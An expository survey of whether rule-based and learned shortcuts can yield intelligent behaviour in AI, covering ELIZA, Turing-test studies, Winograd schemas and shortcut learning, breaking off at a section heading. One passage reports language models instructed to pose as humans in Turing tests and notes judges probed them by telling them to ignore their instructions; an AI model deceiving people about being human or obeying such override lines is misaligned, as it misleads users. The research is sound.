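# Whether heuristic hacks can reach intelligent behaviour in language processing and robotics

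## What the claim says and what counts as a heuristic hack

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used shortcuts to build programs that converse, answer questions and steer robots. These shortcuts are rules or learned cues that give the right answer on familiar cases without doing what the task calls for. Critics have long claimed that such methods stop improving before they reach intelligent behaviour, so general AI, meaning a system able to handle the range of tasks that people handle, needs something else. They first made the claim about hand-written programs and later extended it to neural networks trained on data. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as a shortcut.

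In *On Our Best Behaviour*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2014) illustrates the difference by asking whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone has read an answer to this, so people work one out. A steeplechase is a race over high hedges, and a crocodile's legs are too short to clear them, so the answer is no. A program can reach the same answer with much less reasoning by searching its stock of text for crocodiles in steeplechases, finding none, and applying the rule that anything not mentioned there is false. Logicians call this rule the closed-world assumption, and it is sensible in some settings. For example, an airline's timetable lists every flight the airline runs, so a flight missing from the timetable does not exist.

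If the animal is a gazelle instead, the rule still gives "no", because nobody has heard of gazelles running steeplechases either. But a gazelle has long legs and jumps well, so anyone who thinks about legs and hedges will say that it could run one. The two methods agree on the crocodile and disagree on the gazelle. Two test items like these, which differ in one detail that changes the right answer, form a minimal pair. If an examiner asked only about crocodiles and other animals that clearly couldn't run a steeplechase, the rule would give the right answer every time.

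### Definitions

"Heuristic" is the oldest of the terms. Allen Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that computer scientists of the 1950s took an algorithm to be a program guaranteed to solve its problem, perhaps within a stated time. A heuristic was a rule of thumb, approximate and partial knowledge that might or might not help to find a solution.

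A heuristic hack is a quick method that gives acceptable results on expected cases without computing what the task in general requires. The closed-world rule is a heuristic hack for questions about animals and steeplechases. If a programmer put it in, it is a hand-written trick. A learned shortcut is a heuristic hack that a model picked up because a cue irrelevant to the task predicted the right answer in its training data. François Chollet gives an example in *Future of AI*, a chapter of Deep Learning with Python. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. That is the right answer to a trick question about one kilo of each, which appears all over the web, and the model responded to the familiar wording without taking the numbers into account. The link between wording and answer was a spurious correlation, because it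 held in the training data but does not hold in the task.

A general algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer on every case of a task, including new ones. Levesque's earlier paper, *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, contrasts such a procedure with a pure shortcut by imagining a person who cannot add, alone in a room with a book of instructions. The person receives slips of paper, each with twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to hand back the total. One possible book is a giant table. The reader turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and so on down twenty levels to a printed sum. The twenty numbers have 200 digits in all, so the table needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, while the universe has about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms by Levesque's generous count. A table cut to 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what anyone could then store, would contain a randomly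 chosen list with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

The other book is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for adding columns from right to left, with carrying. It works for all 10²⁰⁰ lists, and Levesque argues that a person who memorises it has learned to add.

Even the pamphlet contains a look-up table, however. A table of answers is unworkable for adding twenty long numbers, but a hundred entries cover every pair of single digits. So whether a method is a hack depends on the task as well as the method. Newell similarly thought that the contrast between heuristics and algorithms was hard to treat technically because it depends on things outside the procedure, namely the problem and what the user of the procedure knows about it.

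Hacks usually fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or trained for and the cases it later encounters. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a vision system that generally recognised school buses but failed on one lying on its side on a snowy road. A plateau is a level of performance that more effort of the same kind no longer raises appreciably, though a field can leave it by changing its methods. Identifying a plateau requires evidence that results stayed flat as effort increased, so a single low score is not enough. Marcus alleged that trained networks had reached a plateau in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus.

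### Why a heuristic is not an error

For a short while, "heuristic programming" was one name for the whole field of AI. By 1965, on Newell's account, it had become clear that the main AI programs shared one technique, heuristic search. The program treats a problem as a space of possible steps, far too large to explore in full, and uses rules of thumb to choose the next step and to judge how promising a position is. In the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that looked for proofs in logic, a poor rule of thumb could waste time or miss a proof, but it could not turn a falsehood into a theorem, because every proof still had to follow the rules of logic. The closed-world rule has no such check, so its guess is given as the answer even when it is wrong.

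The approach had mixed success. The logician Hao Wang wrote a theorem prover that used known results of mathematical logic, and it performed much better than the Logic Theorist. In chess, however, the highly successful programs of 1975 used heuristic search, examining about a million positions per move.

People rely on heuristics as well. A fielder running to catch a high ball does not need to work out its path, because keeping the angle of gaze steady while running leads him to the right spot. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the systematic mistakes that rules of thumb cause, and Gerd Gigerenzer has found conditions, mostly where information is scarce, in which a simple rule predicts better than an elaborate method. Showing that a machine uses a rule of thumb therefore proves little about its intelligence, since people would fail the same test.

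### Three versions of the claim

The claim that hacks stop short comes in three versions, and evidence can refute one of them while leaving another standing.

The mildest version of the claim is that programmers who keep adding hand-written rules reach a plateau short of intelligent behaviour. A hand-written system would count against this if it kept improving as programmers added rules, until it reached the human level even on cases they had not seen when they wrote the rules. The success of trained networks does not count against it, since nobody wrote the networks' rules.

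A broader version of the claim covers any single shortcut, whether a programmer wrote it or a model learned it. This version is close to true by definition, because if a cue differs from what the task requires, a system that relies on it alone will get some cases wrong. Experiments can still test how common those cases are and whether more data of the same kind eliminates them. To refute the claim, researchers would have to show that a system depends on one cue, for instance by altering the cue and observing that the answer changes, and then find that the system stays accurate under a distribution shift.

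The strongest version of the claim is that the performance of even a very large collection of shortcuts levels off. Chollet defends this version in Deep Learning with Python. He argues that a language model collects millions of small text-processing programs by learning to predict the next word across a web-sized body of text, and that a prompt selects which one to run. On his account, the model fails on anything without a counterpart in its training data, and making it larger adds programs without fixing this weakness. As evidence he cites addition, where models without a calculator got only about 70% of sums right and did better on more common digits, as one would expect if they were interpolating between remembered sums. He also regards fixes for particular failures, such as the one about steel and feathers, as patches for one prompt at a time. Chollet was describing models up to about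 2024, so his examples don't show whether later models have the same weakness. A system of this sort would have what Marcus calls pointillistic intelligence, working in many cases and failing, somewhat unpredictably, in others that look much the same.

The claim about collections is hard to test. A high score does not refute it, because the model may have learned a general algorithm for the task rather than a collection of shortcuts. A string of odd failures at one moment does not confirm it, because such failures do not show that progress has plateaued. To refute the claim, researchers would have to show that many narrow rules produce a system's answers, and that the same system keeps pace with people on kinds of case absent from its training and keeps improving as the rules accumulate. Fresh test items can show how a system does on new kinds of case, but researchers have to look inside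 it to find out what produces its answers.

Yet the conclusion about general AI depends on this version of the claim. If only single tricks level off, engineers can keep making progress by collecting more of them.

### Semblance and behaviour

Levesque's main concern about cheap tricks is what they teach a science of intelligent behaviour, rather than whether they will plateau. He asks what that science has learned when a program achieves a good semblance of the behaviour by means that seem to have little to do with intelligence. He answers that the behaviour itself matters, including what it depends on and how it can come about, and that the semblance does not. For example, answering questions about steeplechases depends on knowing something about legs and hedges and putting the two together. A program that says "no" to everything unfamiliar accounts for none of this, even if all its answers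 happen to be right.

Levesque considers two ways to dismiss the complaint and rejects both. One is to say that the intuition behind it is wrong, and that intelligence really is just a bag of tricks. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came close to this view in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he attributed intelligence to the diversity of the mind's parts and denied that it rested on any single principle. Levesque can cite the gazelle example as some evidence against this view. The behaviour in question was answering questions of a certain kind, and the trick reproduced only the part of that behaviour that one question happened to test. A defender can reply that the gazelle question merely calls for another trick, which turns the dispute into the one about collections of tricks.

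The other way is to agree with philosophers who think behaviour, however good, is too weak a criterion. John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering Chinese messages by following a rule book. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he later restated his conclusion as the claim that running a program is not by itself enough for consciousness or intentionality (the capacity of a mental state to be about something).

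Levesque devised his room for sums as an answer to Searle's Chinese Room. A table big enough to fake addition could not exist, and the pamphlet that could exist would teach its reader to add, so perhaps no real book could produce fluent Chinese without teaching its reader the language. The argument is weakest in the step from sums to conversation. Everyone knows what a procedure for addition looks like, but Levesque grants that nobody knows what the book for Chinese would have to contain. A complete table is also a very crude hack, and rules that each cover many cases would take up far less room. The dispute matters little, though, to whether heuristic hacks plateau. A program that behaved intelligently in every case and understood nothing would prove Searle right, and if it relied on shortcuts, it would also refute the claim that shortcuts cannot reach intelligent behaviour. Levesque's practical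 remedy was to look for questions on which simple tricks fail, such as Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to.

### Neats and scruffies

In the 1970s and 1980s, this dispute was between "neats" and "scruffies". Abelson (1981), in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, put the terms into print and credited them to an unnamed colleague, evidently Roger Schank. Neats wanted one formal method, usually logic. John McCarthy at Stanford hoped to reduce the acts that make up intelligence to axioms. Scruffies, who were strong at MIT and Yale, combined whatever methods worked and wrote large amounts of knowledge about particular subjects into their programs. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, complained that most theories used ingredients too minute and unstructured to explain common-sense thought. According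 to the Jargon File's entry *neats vs. scruffies*, neats thought that scruffy programs succeeded only by accident and gave no insight into how intelligence works.

Scruffy programs could rephrase newspaper reports and make up stories at a time when MIT was celebrating programs that understood stacks of toy blocks, but critics were unimpressed. *EP 4.4* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) quotes Joseph Weizenbaum's verdict that Schank had not shown his scheme to be more than "a collection of heuristics that happen to work on specific classes of examples". Abelson's "ideology machine" supports this criticism. He presented it as a general model of ideology that could take on any set of beliefs, but Wardrip-Fruin found that its procedures, as well as its data, encoded the outlook of the Cold War right. The program tried to dismiss every statement from a source it disliked, even one that its own data supported,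 so replacing its beliefs would not have made it a model of a liberal. The scruffies also had an argument of principle. In the newsgroup thread *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), the philosopher Aaron Sloman maintained that any working intelligence must become messy, because it cannot check all its beliefs for consistency and, having to act fast, it stores quick conclusions, including mistakes, throughout its memory. He added that the neural networks revived in the 1980s had upset the old division, since they rested on neat mathematics but behaved in a thoroughly scruffy way.

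## Hand-written tricks in language programs and the test designed to defeat them

Weizenbaum was well placed to recognise a collection of heuristics because he had written the most famous one. ELIZA, his program at MIT, held typed conversations in English, and its best-known script made it reply roughly as a psychotherapist would. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the program step by step, with the stated aim of making it look less impressive. Weizenbaum expected readers who saw how it worked to regard it as a curiosity and no longer as intelligent.

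### How ELIZA works

The script is a list of keywords, each with rules for rewriting a sentence that contains it. The program uses most of its mechanisms on one line from Weizenbaum's sample conversation, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." It reads from left to right and reaches the comma before finding a keyword, so it discards "Well". It swaps pronouns as it reads the rest, which gives "your boyfriend made you come here". "My" is also a keyword, so the program then turns to the rules for it.

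A rule starts with a decomposition pattern, which cuts the sentence into numbered parts. The first pattern the program tries under "my" matches only "your" followed by a word that the script labels as family, such as "mother" or "father". "Boyfriend" has no such label, so this pattern fails. The next one matches "your" with any words before and after it, which makes part 3 "boyfriend made you come here". Each pattern has a list of reassembly rules, which are templates for the reply. The first template for this pattern is "your" plus part 3, so ELIZA prints "Your boyfriend made you come here", much as a therapist might repeat a patient's words to draw her out.

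ELIZA uses every template for a pattern before repeating one. Later in the conversation, the patient mentions a parent in four remarks where "my" is the keyword. ELIZA asks for more about the family, asks who else in the family takes care of the patient, repeats "your father", and asks what else comes to mind about him. These replies come from the script's four templates for family words, in the order Weizenbaum typed them, though they look like growing interest in the father.

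If a sentence contains several keywords, the program uses the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "I" comes first, but Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it usually have a particular person in mind. The program can then reply with a question about who that is. He pointed out that rules like this one give the script a little knowledge about the world.

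When a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA can fall back on a stock line such as "Please go on" or on a reply it stored earlier. It composes and stores one of these extra replies whenever "my" is the top keyword. Near the end of the sample conversation, the patient types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints its oldest stored reply, a question about whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". It would have printed the same reply to any other input without a keyword, though here it seems to have connected the boyfriend with the bullies.

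If a conversation opens with either "My father is alive" or "My father is dead", ELIZA replies "Tell me more about your family", because neither "alive" nor "dead" is in its script. Ranking keywords can make the replies worse. Weizenbaum gave "computer" a rank of 50, the highest in the script, so "My wife left me for a man who sells computers" produces "Do computers worry you".

Few people typed such things, partly because Weizenbaum had chosen the setting well. A psychiatrist is one of the few people who can hold a conversation while appearing to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The patient therefore supplies the intelligence. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

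Weizenbaum thought that a real test of understanding was whether listeners could draw valid conclusions from what they heard. Someone who says he isn't married and later mentions his wife may be divorced, widowed or confused, but ELIZA cannot detect the discrepancy because it discards almost all of its input. Weizenbaum concluded that the program's design, rather than any particular script, limited how far it could be extended. This is an early form of the claim that adding hand-written rules eventually stops helping, although his reason applies only to programs that retain little of their input. The largest script at the time had about 50 keywords, so nobody had come near the limit in practice.

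### Evasion and jokes in the Loebner Prize

Other programmers also chose to imitate characters who aren't expected to make sense. PARRY, a 1972 program, used pattern matching and templates to imitate a patient with schizophrenia. From the early 1990s, the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Alan Turing's test, gave people a reason to refine such methods. In the test, a judge converses by text and has to tell the machine from the person.

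A judge in a contest asks questions, so a program cannot rely on him to carry the conversation as ELIZA's patients did. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) reports that the transcripts contained puns, jokes, quotations, emotional outbursts and points of order, but hardly ever a direct answer to a question. Programmers had written much of this material in advance. A joke is useful to such a program because it suits almost any question and looks like a sign of personality. The judge cannot tell whether his partner cannot or will not answer, and if he asks again he may get another joke. The conversation lasts only five minutes, so he runs out of time before he can find out.

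These programs won the contest's smaller annual prizes. But according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), nobody ever won the grand prize for passing robustly, and the contest ended in 2020. Programmers added tricks for nearly thirty years without a robust pass, which is some evidence that the gains from hand-written rules level off. It is weak evidence about intelligent behaviour in general, though, because the contest rewarded better evasions and gave programmers little reason to write rules that answered questions.

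### ELIZA beside large language models

Researchers have since brought ELIZA back as a baseline for large language models. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, judges took ELIZA for human 22% of the time, slightly more often than the best version of GPT-3.5, at 20%. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then used the stricter arrangement that Turing proposed. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after at most five minutes had to choose which was the person. The participants, 126 students in San Diego and 158 paid online workers, served as the judges and human partners. The software delayed each machine reply to imitate reading, thinking and typing.

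Over 1,023 games, a judge who guessed at random would have picked the machine half the time. The actual rates were as follows.

| Machine | All judges | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
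| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s script, to check that the judges were paying attention. If the judges had picked ELIZA as the human half the time, a language model's score of 50% would have been meaningless. They picked ELIZA far less than half the time, but in both groups they picked GPT-4.5 with a persona more often than the real people.

The persona was a set of written instructions telling the model to play an introverted 19-year-old interested in internet culture, use some slang, leave out full stops and keep most replies under five words. They also told it not to have or claim wide knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum's therapist had the same advantage of not being expected to know much. The persona was therefore a hand-written trick on top of a trained model, and it doubled GPT-4.5's success rate.

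Jones and Bergen concede that style contributed to the result, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because the model has to seem more human than a real person each time. This doesn't quite follow, since a machine can win that comparison on style if judges decide by style. Many judges did. The most common reasons they gave concerned how their partner wrote and how the conversation flowed, and only about 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. A better argument against tricks as the whole explanation is that LLaMa reached only 56% with the same persona, so something in GPT-4.5 also made a difference. The experiment didn't test GPT-4o with the persona, so it can't show how much instructions alone would improve a model that loses to people without them.

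ELIZA's 23% partly reflects what judges expected of an AI, so it doesn't show that a script with a few dozen keywords handles language as well as GPT-4o. Many judges who chose ELIZA did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be polite and well informed. One judge, who was 87% confident, rejected the real person as too hostile. A judge's belief that the partner lacked some piece of knowledge was among the more reliable signs that the partner was human.

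The experiment shows that a language model with suitable instructions could pass for a person in a short chat with a member of the public. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or told the partner to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. Longer conversations, expert judges or a reward for being right might well change the rates.

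### Winograd schemas

Levesque thought conversation leaves a programmer too many ways to avoid a question, so he proposed a multiple-choice test made from Winograd schemas. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big", and the question is what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, called the special word. Both sentences mention two parties of the same kind, such as two women or two objects, and contain a pronoun that could refer to either. Changing the special word changes which party the pronoun refers to. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 example concerned councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because they "feared" or "advocated" violence.

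The examiner uses only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the party mentioned last will be right about one sentence in the pair and wrong about the other, so its expected score is 50%. The same is true of any rule that ignores the special word, even one the examiner has never thought of, whereas such a rule could score above 50% on an ordinary list of difficult questions.

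A trick therefore has to use the special word to beat chance. An obvious way is to count which of the two parties appears more often near that word in ordinary text. This works on "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since writers often mention racecars and speed together. Levesque and colleagues excluded such sentences for this reason. They recommended replacing the racecar with a delivery truck, or using people's names, since "Joan" and "Susan" have no particular connection with giving or receiving help.

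Levesque also foresaw a trick that ignores the nouns. A program could take the relation in the sentence (one thing doesn't fit in another) and the property (being small), then search the web to count which of the two things usually has that property. People complain that clothes won't fit in a small suitcase or that a sofa won't fit in a small room, so the counts favour the container, which is the right answer for the trophy sentence. To defeat this trick, Levesque changed "because" to "despite". If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase despite the fact that it is so small, the small thing is the trophy. The relation and the property haven't changed, so a program that counts only those still wrongly answers "the suitcase".

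A programmer can add a rule that reverses the answer after "despite", but an examiner can then write a sentence that defeats it. The test resists hand-written tricks only if passing it requires more rules than programmers can write.

Levesque also wanted guessing to be costly. If a program answers N questions and gets some of them wrong, its score is

max(0, N − k × Wrong) / N,

where k is the penalty for each error. With N = 25 and k = 5, two errors give (25 − 10)/25 = 0.6, and three give (25 − 15)/25 = 0.4. Five or more errors give 0. A program that guesses will make 12 or 13 errors on average, and it will make fewer than five only about once in 2,200 tests, so its expected score is practically 0.

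### How the test fell

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), some of the test's creators explain how systems defeated it. Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas, about three an hour, and Leora Morgenstern helped to develop the challenge. Their co-authors were Thomas Lukasiewicz, Gary Marcus and Vid Kocijan. Kocijan had built one of those systems as a graduate student.

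Hand-built systems made little progress. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and faced 60 pronoun questions that the organisers had meant as a preliminary round. The best got 58% right. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, and they scored at chance level on new ones. Another rule-based system had scored 69% on one selection of schemas, but did no better than chance when other researchers tested it on a different selection. In 2018 a program that searched for relevant text and applied rules to it became the first to beat chance on the standard set of 273 sentences, with 57.1%.

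One experiment suggests that the difficulty lay in interpreting the sentences, because the rules of inference worked fairly well once people had done that. A reasoning program from 2019 solved 84.2% of the schemas when people prepared each sentence for it and supplied the background knowledge. When a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, took over the preparation, the reasoning program solved fewer than half. These results fit the claim that hand-written rules reach a plateau, but they come from only a few systems over a few years. Researchers lost interest in the approach when language models overtook it, so nobody knows what another decade of work would have achieved.

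A language model assigns probabilities to text. The simplest way to use one here is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and choose the more probable sentence. In 2018 a model used without special training on pronouns reached 63.7%. Kocijan and others then took BERT, a larger network that Google had trained on a great deal of text, trained it further on pronoun examples, and reached 72.5% in May 2019. That November a team using a similar but stronger network, RoBERTa, reported 90.1%. People score about 92% in most tests of this kind.

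Levesque's strict scoring formula would have made this rise look like a plateau near zero until the middle of 2019, followed by a sudden leap, although accuracy had been climbing for more than a year. If errors are scattered at random, a system with 57.1% accuracy scores almost nothing on a 25-question test with k = 5, and one with 72.5% averages about 0.04. The average is about 0.5 at 90.1% accuracy and about 0.6 at the human level of 92%.

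RoBERTa's success relied on WinoGrande, a much larger set of about 44,000 sentences that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had assembled with the help of online workers. They hoped to make a test that a machine could not pass without common sense, and used an automatic filter to remove easy items. The filter used RoBERTa to convert each item into a list of numbers, then trained many very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If more than three quarters of the classifiers got an item right, it probably contained a giveaway, and the filter could discard it. After several rounds, 12,282 items remained.

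The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining items had no twin, so a rule that ignored the special word was no longer guaranteed to score 50% on them. They also found items that the filter should have caught. In one, the doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves recently. "Anxiety" and "nerves" often appear together in ordinary text, which is enough to find the answer. The best system scored 79.1% when WinoGrande came out and about 91% by 2021, compared with 94% for people.

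### Was the test weak, or did the models learn?

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test common sense. The creators had assumed that a machine would need background knowledge to work out what "it" refers to, because people do. They now regard that as a mistake. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about it in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow kind of sentence. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) offers the same diagnosis and compares the schemas with the Turing test, which also had weaknesses that a program could exploit.

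Some of the schemas were too easy. A 2018 study found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the standard 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the thing to be repaired is obviously the roof. But these sentences cannot account for RoBERTa's overall score of 90.1%, because even if it got all 37 right, it must have solved at least 88% of the other 236.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found more serious problems, attributing the apparent progress to lenient scoring, the kind of leftover cues that trained models pick up from their data, and knowledge leaked from large training sets. Scores fell considerably when they corrected for these. Other researchers collected right and wrong explanations for the answers and found that models choosing the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation. The test was also narrow, with only one schema involving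 reasoning about what people know of other people's beliefs.

There is also evidence for the opposite reading, that models had acquired at least some of the relevant knowledge. The standard schemas had been on the web since about 2011, but the test part of another benchmark, WNLI, came from a previously unreleased collection, so models could not have memorised it. The RoBERTa model that scored 90.1% on the public schemas scored 85.6% on this collection, so memorised answers can explain only a small part of its success. GPT-3, a much larger language model, scored 88.3% on the public set in 2020 without special training on schemas. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's criticism was aimed at models with such training and does not apply to models without it. They also think language models would probably cope with schemas on subjects missing from the collection.

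In 2012 Levesque and colleagues called it "wildly implausible" that statistics about words could switch the answer between "feared" and "advocated". Text evidently contains more information about councillors and demonstrators than they supposed. People still disagree about whether a network that extracts this information has knowledge or only a very good trick for pronouns, and the difference should show up when the task changes. Someone who knows why the trophy doesn't fit can use the same fact to pack a van, follow a film in which somebody packs one, or judge whether a quart of milk will go into a bottle, while a trick for pronouns wouldn't help with any of these tasks.

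Kocijan and colleagues believed that the systems of their time failed this kind of test. GPT-3, for instance, failed on an example from Eugene Charniak's 1972 thesis, an early attempt to make a computer understand children's stories. Their view is reasonable for models up to about 2022, but neither it nor the scores, which end in 2021, can be applied to later models. Another high score on the schemas would not settle the question for a newer model, because both readings predict it. A better experiment would take the facts behind schemas the model solves and test whether it can still use them in tasks with no pronoun to resolve.

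## Shortcuts that trained language models learn from their data

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's tricks into its script himself, so he could read every one of them there. Language models, by contrast, picked up from their data the cues that Elazar and colleagues blamed for part of the progress on Winograd schemas. A trained network holds no list of its rules that a programmer could inspect, so researchers usually discover a learned shortcut by guessing what it might be and building test items on which it gives the wrong answer.

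### How a network learns a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the process with a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When stars and moons appeared elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

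At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures favours shape over the other two. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which for one picture is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If position alone brings p close to 1 on every picture, the loss is close to 0, and learning about shape could hardly reduce it further.

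The outcome therefore depends on which rule the network can fit most easily. The standard training method favours simple functions, and large adjustments at each step favour patterns that many examples share. Which functions are simple depends on the network's design. In the star and moon network, every pixel had its own connections, so the network could easily use position but would have had to learn each shape again for each place. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

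Ordinary testing does not reveal these shortcuts. Developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so a spurious correlation in one is also in the other, and the failure appears only when the kind of data changes (a distribution shift). Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia there to make its predictions. Robots trained in simulation can fail in a similar way in the real world.

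More data of the same kind does little to prevent shortcuts. If nine out of ten cows in a thousand photographs stand on grass, about nine out of ten will in a million photographs too, and grass remains a good cue for "cow". To weaken that cue, someone has to add photographs of cows elsewhere, such as on beaches.

### Answering without the first sentence

Natural language inference was the first language task in which researchers measured learned shortcuts on a large scale. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, online workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

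In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to do the task properly. It still got 67% right on SNLI and 52% to 54% on the two MultiNLI test sets. Always choosing the most frequent answer would have scored about 35%.

The workers had also used shortcuts. To contradict a premise quickly, they added a word such as "not" or "nobody", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which is incompatible with almost any activity. Many SNLI premises describe photographs of dogs, so "cat" also became a sign of contradiction. For a sentence that might or might not be true, workers often added a purpose, as in a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For a sentence that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors".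 The instructions may have encouraged this, since their worked example used both "animals" and "outdoors".

To see whether full systems relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three systems scored 93% on the easy SNLI items and 73% on the hard ones. On one MultiNLI test set, the figures were 88% and 64%. The usual scores had evidently overstated the systems' ability. But 73% is about twice what guessing would give, so the systems had also learned something from the premise, and some easy items may have been easy for other reasons.

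Such cues are hard to remove. If a researcher deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that the answer is not contradiction. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also guess the answers in model-written collections without seeing the premise. Classifiers trained on one such collection did much better on the others than on SNLI, which suggests that different models leave similar cues.

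Another approach keeps the data but gives less weight in training to examples with cues that give away the answer. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that removing this correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. However, an ordinary SNLI test is poorly suited to measuring the benefit, because a model can score well on it by using the same cues as in the training data.

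### Word overlap and the HANS test

A system can read both sentences and still use a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems answered "follows" whenever every word of the hypothesis was also in the premise. They also tested two narrower rules. One accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so it infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The other accepts any complete clause or phrase from the premise, so it infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Their test, HANS, has 30,000 items made from 30 sentence templates, and the rules give the right answer on half of the items.

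The overlap rule gives the wrong answer for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The rule checks whether each word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. They all do, so it answers "follows". But "was paid by" means that the actor paid the doctor, so it does not follow that the doctor paid the actor.

Swapping the two nouns in the hypothesis gives "The actor paid the doctor", which does follow. The two hypotheses contain the same words, so a rule that ignores word order must give the same answer for both. BERT, the Google network that Kocijan later adapted to Winograd schemas, got 100% of the passive items right when the hypothesis followed and 0% when it did not.

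BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time when the rules gave the right answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, it was right on 16% of the word-overlap items, 4% of the unbroken-run items and 16% of the clause items, where random guessing would have scored 50%. Three older systems also scored far below chance on these items.

The training data favoured the overlap rule. In MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. The rule was right in 89% of the cases where it applied, and the counterexamples made up less than 0.1% of the data. In 133 of the counterexamples, the premise contained a negative that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network could handle these by keeping the overlap rule and adding another shortcut for negatives.

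BERT could probably have done better with the same design, since an earlier study had found that it was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore mainly blamed the training data. They tested this by adding 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates to it, and BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS.

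That could mean that BERT had learned some grammar or that it had memorised 30 templates, so a follow-up experiment repeated the training with some templates left out. When the training included only passives where the hypothesis followed, BERT scored 0% on those where it didn't. It also scored 0% on the unseen kind when the training included only the other kind. Each time, it seems to have learned a new shortcut, which was to give all passives the same answer.

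BERT did better on sentences with subject and object exchanged ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators"), scoring 100% even though its training left out that template. On short comparisons written by other researchers, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, the extra training on counterexamples raised its score on the hard cases from 28% to 73%. On long comparisons, the score rose only from 26% to 33%. The counterexamples thus removed the shortcut for the kinds of sentence they covered, but had uneven effects on other kinds.

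### A near-human score that fell to chance

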